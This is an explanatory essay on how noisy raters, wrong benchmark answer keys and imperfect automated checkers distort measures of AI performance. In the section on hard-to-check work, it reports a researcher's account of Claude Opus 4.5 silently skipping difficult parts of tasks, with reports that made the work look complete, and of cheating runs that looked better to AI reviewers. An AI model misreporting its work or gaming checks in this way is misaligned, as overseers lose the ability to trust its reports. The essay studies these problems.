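If raters' backgrounds made no difference, the professionals' six language pairs would favour human translators this strongly about 1% of the time. But the professionals also rated different languages, including Icelandic and Estonian, where machines were clearly weaker, and they used a more detailed method on two pairs. The table is consistent with weaker raters missing a shortfall in the machine translations, but a proper test needs raters with different backgrounds to judge the same translations.

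Kocmi and colleagues also measured the correlation between raters, which ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Like reliability, this correlation depends on the systems as well as the raters. Average scores ranged from 1 to 79 out of 100 for Arabic, but only from 71 to 88 for Chinese, where the correlation was 0.23.

### Slower and more expert raters

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) ran the test for English to Russian in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*. They had 13 professional translators, working without time pressure, rate a human translation and seven leading machine translations from WMT24. They also had in-house evaluators use WMT's method. These evaluators were native Russian speakers with good English but weren't required to have translation experience.

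| Raters | Median time per passage and system | Errors found per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT24 | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

If all the errors that the professionals marked were real, the WMT raters missed about 86% of them. Missed errors make every translation look closer to perfect and more like the others. Suppose one translation contains five errors and the best available contains two. A rater who notices 14% of errors will on average find 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second, so a gap of three errors shrinks to 0.4. The WMT scores for these passages divided the eight translations into two statistically distinct groups, while the professionals' scores divided them into seven.

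The professionals also put the machines further behind the human translation. A negative number in the next table means that the machine scored higher.

| System | Points behind the human translation, WMT raters | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | −1.4 | −3.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.6 | −2.5 | 3.3 |
| Unbabel Tower 70B | −0.4 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
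| Llama 3 70B | 10.8 | 9.8 | 13.8 |

All seven machines fell further behind, by 3.8 points on average. They were all compared with the same human translation, so a higher relative score for it widens every gap, and the seven results are not independent evidence. The definition of quality also changed, because the professionals rated accuracy and fluency separately and Popov and colleagues averaged the two, which gives fluency more weight than WMT's scale does. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machines may have passed the human translator in accuracy but still lag in fluency.

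A count of errors weighted by severity moved in the opposite direction. The human translation came first when the WMT raters marked the errors but third when the professionals did, behind Dubformer and Claude 3.5. Careful raters also find faults in human work, so weak raters can hide where AI falls short of humans or where humans fall short of AI. Some of the extra marks may not be real errors. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical passage from WMT's 2026 test in which most of the marked errors were matters of taste.

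A translation researcher re-read 40 documents from the Serbian results in WMT25 and found that the official raters had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked some correct passages as errors. Judging by the new ratings, the official raters had overrated Claude and somewhat underrated the human translation, though Gemini still beat the human translation.

The same researcher also marked passages that were exceptionally natural while keeping the full meaning. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation, 3.5% in Gemini's and 5.7% in the output of GemTrans, a system that ranked in the middle and made many grammatical errors. A method that only subtracts points for errors gives no credit for such passages, so it underestimates how far a correct but flat translation falls short of an excellent one. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this is one reason literary texts, surprisingly,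 received the highest scores.

For most passages in WMT25, at least one system's translation scored 90 or more, although even the best single system often scored less. Noise inflates the highest of about 19 scores, so this comparison can overstate the shortfall that better selection could remove. If 19 translations were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score would average about 9 points too high, ignoring the cap at 100.

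Human translation isn't a fixed reference point. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked translations in 21 language pairs with an automatic scoring system. Translations people made by editing a draft had an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for those people wrote from scratch. These ranks are not human judgements, and the scoring system may favour polished text. If the difference is real, comparing AI output with unaided human translation understates how much better the output could be.

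### Estimating raters' errors without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was a group of anaesthetists assessing whether patients were fit for surgery. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote on each item. It treats these as correct and calculates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these two calculations until the results stop changing.

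A small example shows why this can work. Ana, Ben and Cal mark many translations as acceptable or unacceptable. Half are acceptable, and each rater is equally accurate on both kinds, with independent mistakes. Ana and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ana and Cal 58%, and Ben and Cal 56%. Youden's J, as defined earlier, here equals twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, and for any two raters

agreement = (1 + J of one × J of the other) ÷ 2

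The three agreement rates therefore give products of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's J:

0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64

Ana's J is 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The other products then give accuracies of 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal. This assumes that the raters do better than chance, since three raters who were wrong as often as these are right would produce the same agreement rates.

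The evaluator can also use the accuracies to weight the votes. Suppose Ana accepts a translation and Ben and Cal reject it. Ana's vote favours acceptance by 9 to 1, Ben's favours rejection by 4 to 1 and Cal's favours rejection by 3 to 2. Multiplying these gives odds of 9 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1.5 to 1 that the translation is acceptable, so the evaluator accepts it with 60% confidence, even though most of the raters rejected it.

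This calculation fails badly when raters share mistakes. For example, two crowd workers who both prefer literal translations might replace Ben and Cal. Each is right 70% of the time, and they always make the same mistakes, so they always agree with each other. They agree with Ana 66% of the time. The calculation now gives an accuracy of 100% for the crowd workers and 66% for Ana. Adding more workers with the same preference would make the wrong result look more certain.

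Using more raters helps when their mistakes are independent. On one set of comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single worker matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three workers matched it 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Given that rate, the majority of three would match a researcher about 78% of the time if all mistakes were independent. On the same assumption, the majority of an unlimited number of workers would match only 84% of the time, because the researchers make mistakes too.

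Giving raters information they lack can help more than adding raters. Zouhar and colleagues argue that judging a good translation often takes as much skill as producing it, so a judge may miss an error for the same reason the translator made it. Their benchmark attaches specific rules to each of 3,456 difficult inputs. One input says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated it into Czech with a feminine word for nurses. The rule for this input states that the nurses are men and warns against that word, so a person or AI that would have made the same mistake can still catch it. The rules cover only weaknesses that contributors have already noticed, so a translation that passes them may have other faults.

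### When several ratings are defensible

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each item has one right answer. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want a short summary of a lease and the other half want every clause. The short summary is worth 9 to the first group and 5 to the second, and the long one is worth 5 and 9. Both average 7, so neither is the single best output. A system that always gives the short summary matches the best average possible from giving everyone the same version, but falls 2 points short, on average, of a system that gives each user the version they prefer. Averaging more ratings estimates the 7 more precisely but hides the fact that each group has a version worth 9 to it. The evaluator has to decide whose preferences count, and whether the system could have known them, before calculating the best achievable score.

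Agreement figures can't separate reasonable disagreement from error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling studies. Agreement between people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.61 in the seven studies where it was higher and 0.28 in the other seven. Excluding one old model, AI models' agreement with people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 in the first group and from 0.29 to 0.44 in the second. The low figures could mean that the labels were hard to assign or that several were reasonable. Agreement also depends on the question raters are asked. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), alpha for people rating the same comments ranged from 0.54 to 0.81 across questions.

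Asking raters the same question twice helps to distinguish error from legitimate disagreement. A rater whose answer changes was uncertain or careless, while one who repeats the answer and gives a good reason for it may hold a legitimate minority view. The reason matters because raters can also repeat a mistake.

In 2025, Guerdan and colleagues studied "rating indeterminacy", which occurs when a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating. Most studies force raters to choose one. People and AI judges may choose differently even when they consider the same ratings reasonable, so their measured agreement can be misleading. Guerdan and colleagues instead asked raters for every rating they considered reasonable. In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, the usual method sometimes selected an AI judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected.

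### How well a perfect judge could match noisy ratings

As mentioned earlier, noise in human ratings limits how closely even a perfect judge can match them. Cumlin calls the highest possible correlation ρ-Perfect, and estimates it from a single set of ratings:

ρ-Perfect = √((V − D) ÷ V)

V is the variance of the items' average ratings. D is the part of V that comes from disagreement among raters. The evaluator calculates D by dividing the variance of each item's ratings by that item's number of ratings, then averaging the results over all items. The method works even when some items have more ratings or more disagreement than others, because the division is done separately for each item. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items and three ratings of each.

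Suppose five people rate each item, the average ratings have a variance (V) of 0.5, and the individual ratings of an item have a variance of 1. D is then 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, and ρ-Perfect is √((0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5), or 0.77. An AI judge whose scores correlate at 0.70 with these averages is close to that ceiling. With 20 raters per item, D would be 0.05, V would fall to 0.35, and the ceiling would rise to 0.93.

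The same limit affects measured shortfall. If the five-rater figures describe competing answers to the same prompt, and quality and noise are normally distributed, an evaluator who took the human averages as the truth would report that a perfect judge had recovered only 77% of the possible gain.

Cumlin tested ρ-Perfect by splitting the raters in four datasets into halves. If ρ-Perfect is accurate, its square in one half should equal the correlation between the two halves' average ratings. The square was within 0.01 of the correlation for films, music and one set of speech clips, and 0.04 too low for another set. Errors that all raters share would appear in both halves, so this test can't detect them. The "perfect" judge in ρ-Perfect predicts the average rating of a large crowd of similar raters, including their shared bias.

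The measure is useful for deciding what to improve. Cumlin applied it to DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of recorded speech:

| Recordings | Program's correlation with ratings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Clean speech | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Speech with bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 |

The ratings of distorted speech are noisier, but noise explains only part of the program's poor result there.

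### Work that is hard to check

In translation, professionals could expose the weaknesses of less skilled raters. For some of the work now given to AI systems, even experts may be unable to tell good from bad. The evidence for this is observation and argument rather than measurement.

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research describes his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published study, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. These tended to be the parts that were hardest to do and to check. Its reports listed at length what it had done, which made the work look complete. When he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually replied at once that it hadn't, so a single question could reveal much of the shortfall.

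Greenblatt also used other AIs as reviewers. Their ratings could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs in which the AI cheated and exaggerated achieved less but looked better. If that holds generally, choosing the best-looking of several runs could give a worse result than choosing one at random.

Greenblatt gave the models unusually large tasks with little supervision, and says these problems are probably much rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic's published assessments described both models as well aligned, a difference he attributes partly to his unusual usage. He also acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a model cut corners or lacked the ability to do better. The work falls short of the model's own best only if the model could have done better. Newer models have since replaced both. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the specific problems would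 be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a more general argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) about plans to have AI systems do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. They argue that some of this research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a test on a weak, harmless model reveals about a powerful one. Training a system to win human approval on such tasks removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, so the apparent shortfall would shrink faster than the real one.

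Studies can be much more likely to all be wrong when they share a source of error. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false in a way that invalidates them all, the chance is at least 5%. Adding more human reviewers wouldn't reveal the problem if they all accepted that assumption.

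One objection is that human research also contains undetected errors, but science has still progressed because later work corrects them. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields, but reply that an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. They also expect AI-generated errors to be harder to spot, because they may not resemble human ones and because reviewers will have far more work to check.

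Another objection is that skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to uncheckable ones, a view for which they cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They answer that nobody can confirm this without a way to judge the uncheckable tasks. One way might be to break a large judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably, but they think some of the smaller judgements would still be difficult, and that existing methods can't combine them properly when their errors are related.

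Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, with the experts' verdicts as reference labels. Researchers could then see whether a method of review helps the non-experts find errors they would otherwise miss. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often human reviewers miss such errors or how large the resulting shortfall would be.

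## Audits of benchmark answer keys

Many benchmarks replace live raters with an answer key that people wrote before any system took the test. Those people made mistakes too. A wrong entry in the key is a form of judge bias, because a system that answers that question correctly gets no credit every time the benchmark is run.

### How wrong keys create a false ceiling

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on 8 of them. A system that answers every question correctly scores 92%, and its apparent 8-point shortfall comes entirely from errors in the key.

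Suppose the answer key for a 100-question benchmark is wrong on eight questions, and a system scores 90%. It seems to fall 10 points short. If it answered those eight questions correctly, it made only two real mistakes, and 8 of the 10 points are label error. But if it gave the same eight wrong answers as the key, its true accuracy is 82% and its real shortfall is 18 points. The score alone can't show which case applies.

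For the next table, we assume that a system is equally accurate whether a question's key is right or wrong, and that its mistakes never match a wrong key.

| True accuracy | Score | Apparent shortfall | Part caused by wrong keys | Share of the shortfall that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 54 points | 4 points | 7% |
| 80% | 73.6% | 26.4 | 6.4 | 24% |
| 90% | 82.8% | 17.2 | 7.2 | 42% |
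| 97.8% | 90% | 10 | 7.8 | 78% |
| 100% | 92% | 8 | 8 | 100% |

As systems improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but the number of errors in the answer key stays the same, so those errors account for a larger share of the mistakes the benchmark counts. A rate of key errors that hardly matters for a weak system can account for most of a strong system's apparent shortfall.

Comparing a system with the best of its own attempts removes most of this false shortfall, because a wrong key marks correct answers as wrong in every attempt. The comparison also introduces a smaller error. Suppose the system makes a mistake on 10% of its attempts, and a third of those mistakes match the wrong key. Over eight attempts, it will match the wrong key at least once on 24% of the wrongly keyed questions. The evaluator will then count the mistake as the system's best answer and its usual correct answer as a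 failure. If eight keys in 100 are wrong, this adds about 1.6 points to the measured gap between one attempt and the best of eight.

Wrong keys can also change rankings near the ceiling. Suppose a second system gets three sound questions wrong and matches five of the eight wrong keys. It scores 94% although its true accuracy is only 92%, and it ranks ahead of the perfect system, which scores 92%. In *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), correcting a real benchmark moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place.

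### ImageNet and MMLU

Researchers in image recognition have studied label errors for years. According to Land and Bikel's *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller showed in 2021 that such errors were pervasive in widely used test sets and could affect which model ranked higher.

ImageNet, the field's best-known test, is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel its test images. They found that about 12% of the original labels from 2012 were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one category. Yet scoring against the new labels raised the accuracy of conventionally trained models by at most 1.2%, even though the new scoring accepts any of several valid labels for an image.

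Correcting a label gives a model credit for a right answer that the old label rejected, but also removes credit for a wrong answer that matched it. The small gain suggests these models had often matched the wrong labels, perhaps because their training data had similar mistakes. Some of the mislabelled images may also be hard to recognise. General language models that can read images gained 5% to 6%.

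An early audit of a language model benchmark, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024), checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge test. It found problems ranging from unclear wording to copying mistakes, such as a question whose answer was B in the source but C in MMLU. Because it sampled questions at random, the audit could find wrong keys whether or not any model's answers matched them.

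### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 academic questions. Its creators kept a question only if leading AI models failed to answer it, which made the test very hard but also favoured questions with wrong answer keys.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and a model can answer 90% of the sound ones. The filter removes the 855 sound questions the model answers correctly and keeps the other 95. It also keeps all 50 wrongly keyed questions, provided the model doesn't match their keys. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%. If the model could answer 98% of the sound questions, the share would rise to 72%. Careful review after the filter could remove the wrongly keyed questions, but The Decoder, in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reported that HLE's reviewers spent only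 a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check it fully.

In 2025, The Decoder reported, FutureHouse audited all 321 of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse builds AI agents that search scientific literature, and it used one of them alongside independent experts. It concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that the literature supported about half of the answers and that about a fifth depended on interpretation. One faulty question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and its key gave oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson and predict that it is a solid.

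HLE's creators then did their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how much disagreement an auditor requires before calling an answer wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to check the whole test. Outside experts judged each question and answer, AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left the other 689 as uncertain, often because the answer depended on unstated assumptions or on expertise they didn't have. Some repairs changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so fewer than 1,143 of the repaired questions had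 a faulty question or key.

After the repairs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. The seven models in the results table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points, and their ranking did not change. On questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Its gain on the full test was about 26% of its gain on those questions, which implies that the repairs affected the scoring of roughly a quarter of the test.

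The known errors therefore explained about 10 of the 67 points by which GPT-5.2 had seemed to fall short, or 15%. Based on the earlier table, a modest share is expected for a system with a low score. The uncertain questions may contain more errors. Before the repairs, the models had scored between 8% and 20% on the changed questions, and some of those points were probably for wrong answers that matched wrong keys.

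### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research institute, divides them into Tiers 1–3 and the exceptionally hard Tier 4. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that second reviews had found errors in about one in 20 problems.

The true rate turned out to be far higher. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then examined the benchmark, and in June Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the original problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the details:

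| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that every model scored higher on the new version, while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If every error had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored only 58% on the first version.

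Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, estimated how many problems existing models could solve with repeated attempts. Together, the models had already solved 57%, and further attempts seemed likely to add only a little. The later audit left 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged. The match may be a coincidence, since an error doesn't always stop a model from matching the key, and the models may have failed some sound problems. Even so, errors in the key probably made the models look more limited than they were.

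The same caution applies to a record score from May 2026. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that a system of AI agents had solved 23 of 48 problems in the original Tier 4, or 48%. The audit later corrected or removed 19 of the tier's 50 problems. Some of those 19 may be among the two problems the evaluation left out, so the set of 48 had between 29 and 31 sound problems. If all 23 successes were on sound problems, the system solved 74% to 79% of them, and its shortfall was less than half of the apparent 52 points.

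Epoch corrected most of the faulty problems and removed only 12 of 350, so the higher scores can't have come mainly from dropping hard problems. Another weakness of the audit is that AI helped decide where to look for errors. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, although Anthropic's models now lead the rankings.

### GPQA and a ceiling that models passed

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. For a time, the best models seemed unable to score above about 93%. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* attributes this to faulty questions. It summarises a 2026 audit by an independent researcher, who judged up to 12% of the questions in GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro to be broken. Top models reached about 98% on the cleaned versions. The account is secondhand, and the rise to 98%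 is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the researcher corrected and how many they removed.

LabIndex, a site that compiles benchmark results, cites a separate estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of GPQA Diamond may be invalid. That would be 16 of the 198 questions, so a system that answered every sound question correctly and never matched an invalid key would score 91.9%. But Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page shows Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% in September 2026, or 189 questions. If 16 questions were invalid, the model matched at least seven of their keys, when guessing would match about four.

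Some of the 16 questions may be sound after all. Others may be ambiguous but have a keyed answer that is still the most plausible of the four options, and a model may have learned the key from its training data. An invalid question therefore doesn't lower the highest possible score by a full question, so an evaluator can't find that score by subtracting the error rate from 100%.

### Audits that check only the failures

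An auditor with little time may check the answer key only for the questions a system failed. This finds correct answers that were marked wrong but misses wrong answers that were marked correct, so every correction raises the score.

The system that scored 90% was graded on 100 questions, eight of which had wrong keys. Suppose it answered five of those eight correctly, matched the wrong key on the other three, and missed five questions with correct keys. Its true accuracy is then 92%. An auditor who checks only the ten answers marked wrong finds five wrong keys and raises the score to 95%. The true shortfall is 8 points, so the corrected estimate of 5 is less accurate than the original estimate of 10.

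The auditor can solve this by also checking 30 of the 90 passed questions, chosen at random, and counting each wrong key found among them as three. On average, the auditor finds one and subtracts 3 points, which brings the score back to 92%.

Some models reproduce errors in a benchmark's answer key. Land and Bikel tested 114 models on seven benchmarks, most of which require choosing the best of several responses. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the labels they identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or tuned it too closely to them. An audit of only the items marked as its failures would miss the wrong labels it agreed with, which raised its score.

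Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, used both kinds of audit. On HLE's physics questions, their experts examined only the 98 that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They found that the question or key was faulty in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 4, and the model had made a real mistake in only 8. On two other benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they examined questions regardless of how the model had done. The scores below are averages over repeated attempts.

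| Benchmark | Questions checked | Treatment of faulty questions | GPT-5.6 Sol before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 98 failures out of 202 questions | Removed 86 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | Repaired 29, removed 1 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | Repaired where possible, removed 2 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The removals alone could account for the whole rise on HLE physics. Before the audit, the model answered an average of 95.5 of the 202 questions correctly. Dividing 95.5 by the 116 questions that remained gives 82%, slightly more than the new score. Removing 86 sound questions that the model always failed would have had the same effect. The rise therefore doesn't support the experts' verdicts that the questions were faulty. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often solved these questions correctly, so they weren't simply the ones it found hardest.

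CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence, because 49 of its 50 questions stayed in the test and the grading method didn't change. Its 26-point rise came almost entirely from repaired questions and keys. Repairs can still make a question easier. One CritPt question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without defining the units of its interactions, and two common conventions gave answers that differed by a factor of four. Specifying the convention made the question answerable, but also removed an ambiguity that the model would otherwise have had to detect. The experts tried to add only the information needed for a unique answer, but Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that scores before and after the repairs aren't strictly comparable.

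Most of the rise on CritPt came before the experts repaired any wording, when the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 questions. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official answers, so their experts derived new ones and used a different grader, an AI judge. The comparison also leaves out 14 questions for which they lacked experts. The original score of 32.3% was almost certainly too low, but we can't tell from the rise how much of the error came from the official key and how much from the way the official grader compared answers.

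### Audits that rely on AI

Experts are expensive, so auditors increasingly use AI to find suspicious keys. Land and Bikel's method compares the answers of weak and strong models. If a key is right, stronger models should match it more often. If it is wrong, they should match it less often. For each question, they model

chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) × s

where s rises from 0 to 1 with a model's ability, c is the chance for the weakest models and d is the chance for the strongest. They fit the formula once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. If the second version fits better, strong models are moving away from the key, and the question goes on a list for review.

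The method flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions, and 81% of these had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of those that were not debatable had wrong keys. One of these keys favoured an answer on business etiquette that said women in Japan are expected to take the lead in meetings. Many of the other errors came from older benchmarks, whose questions and keys later developers had copied without checking.

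However, these figures come from AI verdicts, with GPT-5.4 combining the judgements of several strong models to decide which keys were wrong. The method flags keys that strong models reject, and strong models also judged whether those rejections were justified, so a mistake they share would count as a success for the method. Before fitting the formula, Land and Bikel also set aside the 8% of questions to which every general language model gave the same answer. They separately studied the cases where all of these models contradicted the key, but the method can't detect a wrong key that all the models match.

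Errors that the auditing model shares with the system under test make the system look better than it is. If both make the same mistake on a question whose key is correct, the auditor may flag the key as wrong, and a reviewer who accepts the flag gives the system an undeserved point. If both agree with a wrong key, nobody flags it and the system keeps a point it should lose. The shortfall estimated from the corrected key is then too small, most of all for systems that resemble the auditor.

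Human reviewers limit this problem only if they are willing to overrule the AI. The ImageNet annotators reconsidered difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with their labels, and accepted its suggestion about half the time. Volkov and colleagues take this as evidence that people and AI do better together, but also warn that a model's suggestions may sway annotators. HLE-Verified gives some reassurance about favouritism. Several of its creators work on Alibaba's Qwen models, but four of the other six models gained more than Qwen3-Max, which gained 8.2 points.

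Reviewing only the tasks an AI flags reveals its false alarms but not its misses. In Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 15 tasks in a coding benchmark, mostly for weak software tests. Gabor rejected two of the flags and lacked the expertise to judge three more.

People who are looking for faults may also call sound questions faulty. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, acknowledges that the paper's topic may have biased its auditors' labels, and so may their knowledge that some tests were machine-translated. An auditor could measure this tendency by mixing in questions that other experts have already confirmed as sound and counting how many the reviewers call faulty.

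## Automated tests and answer checkers

When a task has an answer key, a program still has to check whether each output matches it. Most software tasks have no key, so the evaluator runs the submitted code on a set of tests and accepts the code if it passes every test.

A program normally gives the same output the same verdict every time, unlike a human rater. All of its error is therefore judge bias, as with a reward model that has fixed weights, and repeating the check does not help measure that bias.

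An automated checker's errors come from gaps in its rule. A checker that compares text character by character will reject "0.5" when the key is "1/2", and a test suite that never tries an empty list will accept code that crashes on one. Once someone notices a gap, a programmer can close it and regrade all the old outputs, which is rarely possible with a rater's lapse of attention. But a system that keeps trying until an output passes is also searching for gaps, even if no one intended it to.

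### Which errors are common

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, rule-based checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, though at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

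A checker's settings can greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The audit that measured this also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

Test suites often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a collection of short programming exercises, 80 times as many tests, measured success fell by up to 19% to 29%. A longer set of tests for MBPP, a similar collection, also rejected many programs that the original tests had accepted, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong, so adding tests can also cause correct programs to be rejected.

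Deliberate search makes the gaps easier to find. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems described earlier, an automated attacker looked for incorrect repairs that would pass the tests. It found one for 18.4% of the tasks with one attempt and for 28.5% with repeated attempts.

### How many accepted answers are correct

Suppose a system draws samples until a checker accepts one, up to a limit of 20. Each sample has a 20% chance of being correct. The checker's true positive rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 5%. Out of 100 samples, it accepts 19 of the 20 correct ones and 4 of the 80 wrong ones, so 19 of the 23 accepted samples are correct, or 82.6%. In general, if p is the share of samples that are correct, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate,

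accuracy of accepted answers = p × T ÷ (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

The checker rejects a sample 77% of the time, so it rejects all 20 with probability 0.77²⁰, or 0.5%, and reports a success rate of 99.5%. At least one of the 20 samples is correct in 98.8% of cases, but the system delivers a correct answer in only 82%. That is nearly 17 points below what perfect selection from the 20 samples would achieve, and almost none of this shortfall appears in the checker's reported success rate.

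The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted answer is correct = odds that a sample is correct × T ÷ F

When this checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by 95 ÷ 5, or 19. If 20% of samples are correct, the odds rise from 1:4 to 19:4. If only 5% are correct, they rise from 1:19 to even, so half of the accepted answers are wrong. At 1%, about 84% of them are wrong. A checker that works well on easy questions can be nearly useless on hard ones, even with the same error rates.

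False acceptances matter much more than false rejections here, because a false acceptance ends the search, while the system can draw another sample after a false rejection. A checker that never rejected a correct answer would raise the accuracy of accepted answers only from 82.6% to 83.3%, but halving the false acceptance rate would raise it to 90.5%.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive an equivalent result for a system that may keep drawing until the checker accepts:

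shortfall from perfect accuracy = (1 − p) × (1 − p × J ÷ share of samples accepted)

J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, as before. In the example, the formula gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.23), or 17.4 points. Two checkers with the same J are not necessarily equally good, because the share of samples accepted also depends on their error rates. A strict checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones has a J of 0.9, as does a lenient one that accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. All the answers that the strict checker accepts are correct, compared with 71% for the lenient one.

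### The limit on resampling

Further attempts can't raise the 82.6%, because an accepted sample is equally likely to be correct whether it was the first or the thousandth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this limits accuracy no matter how many attempts are made. If a stronger system is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, the system in the example can never match it by trying again. This limit doesn't apply when the verifier never accepts a wrong output, as with a proof checker for a correctly stated theorem.

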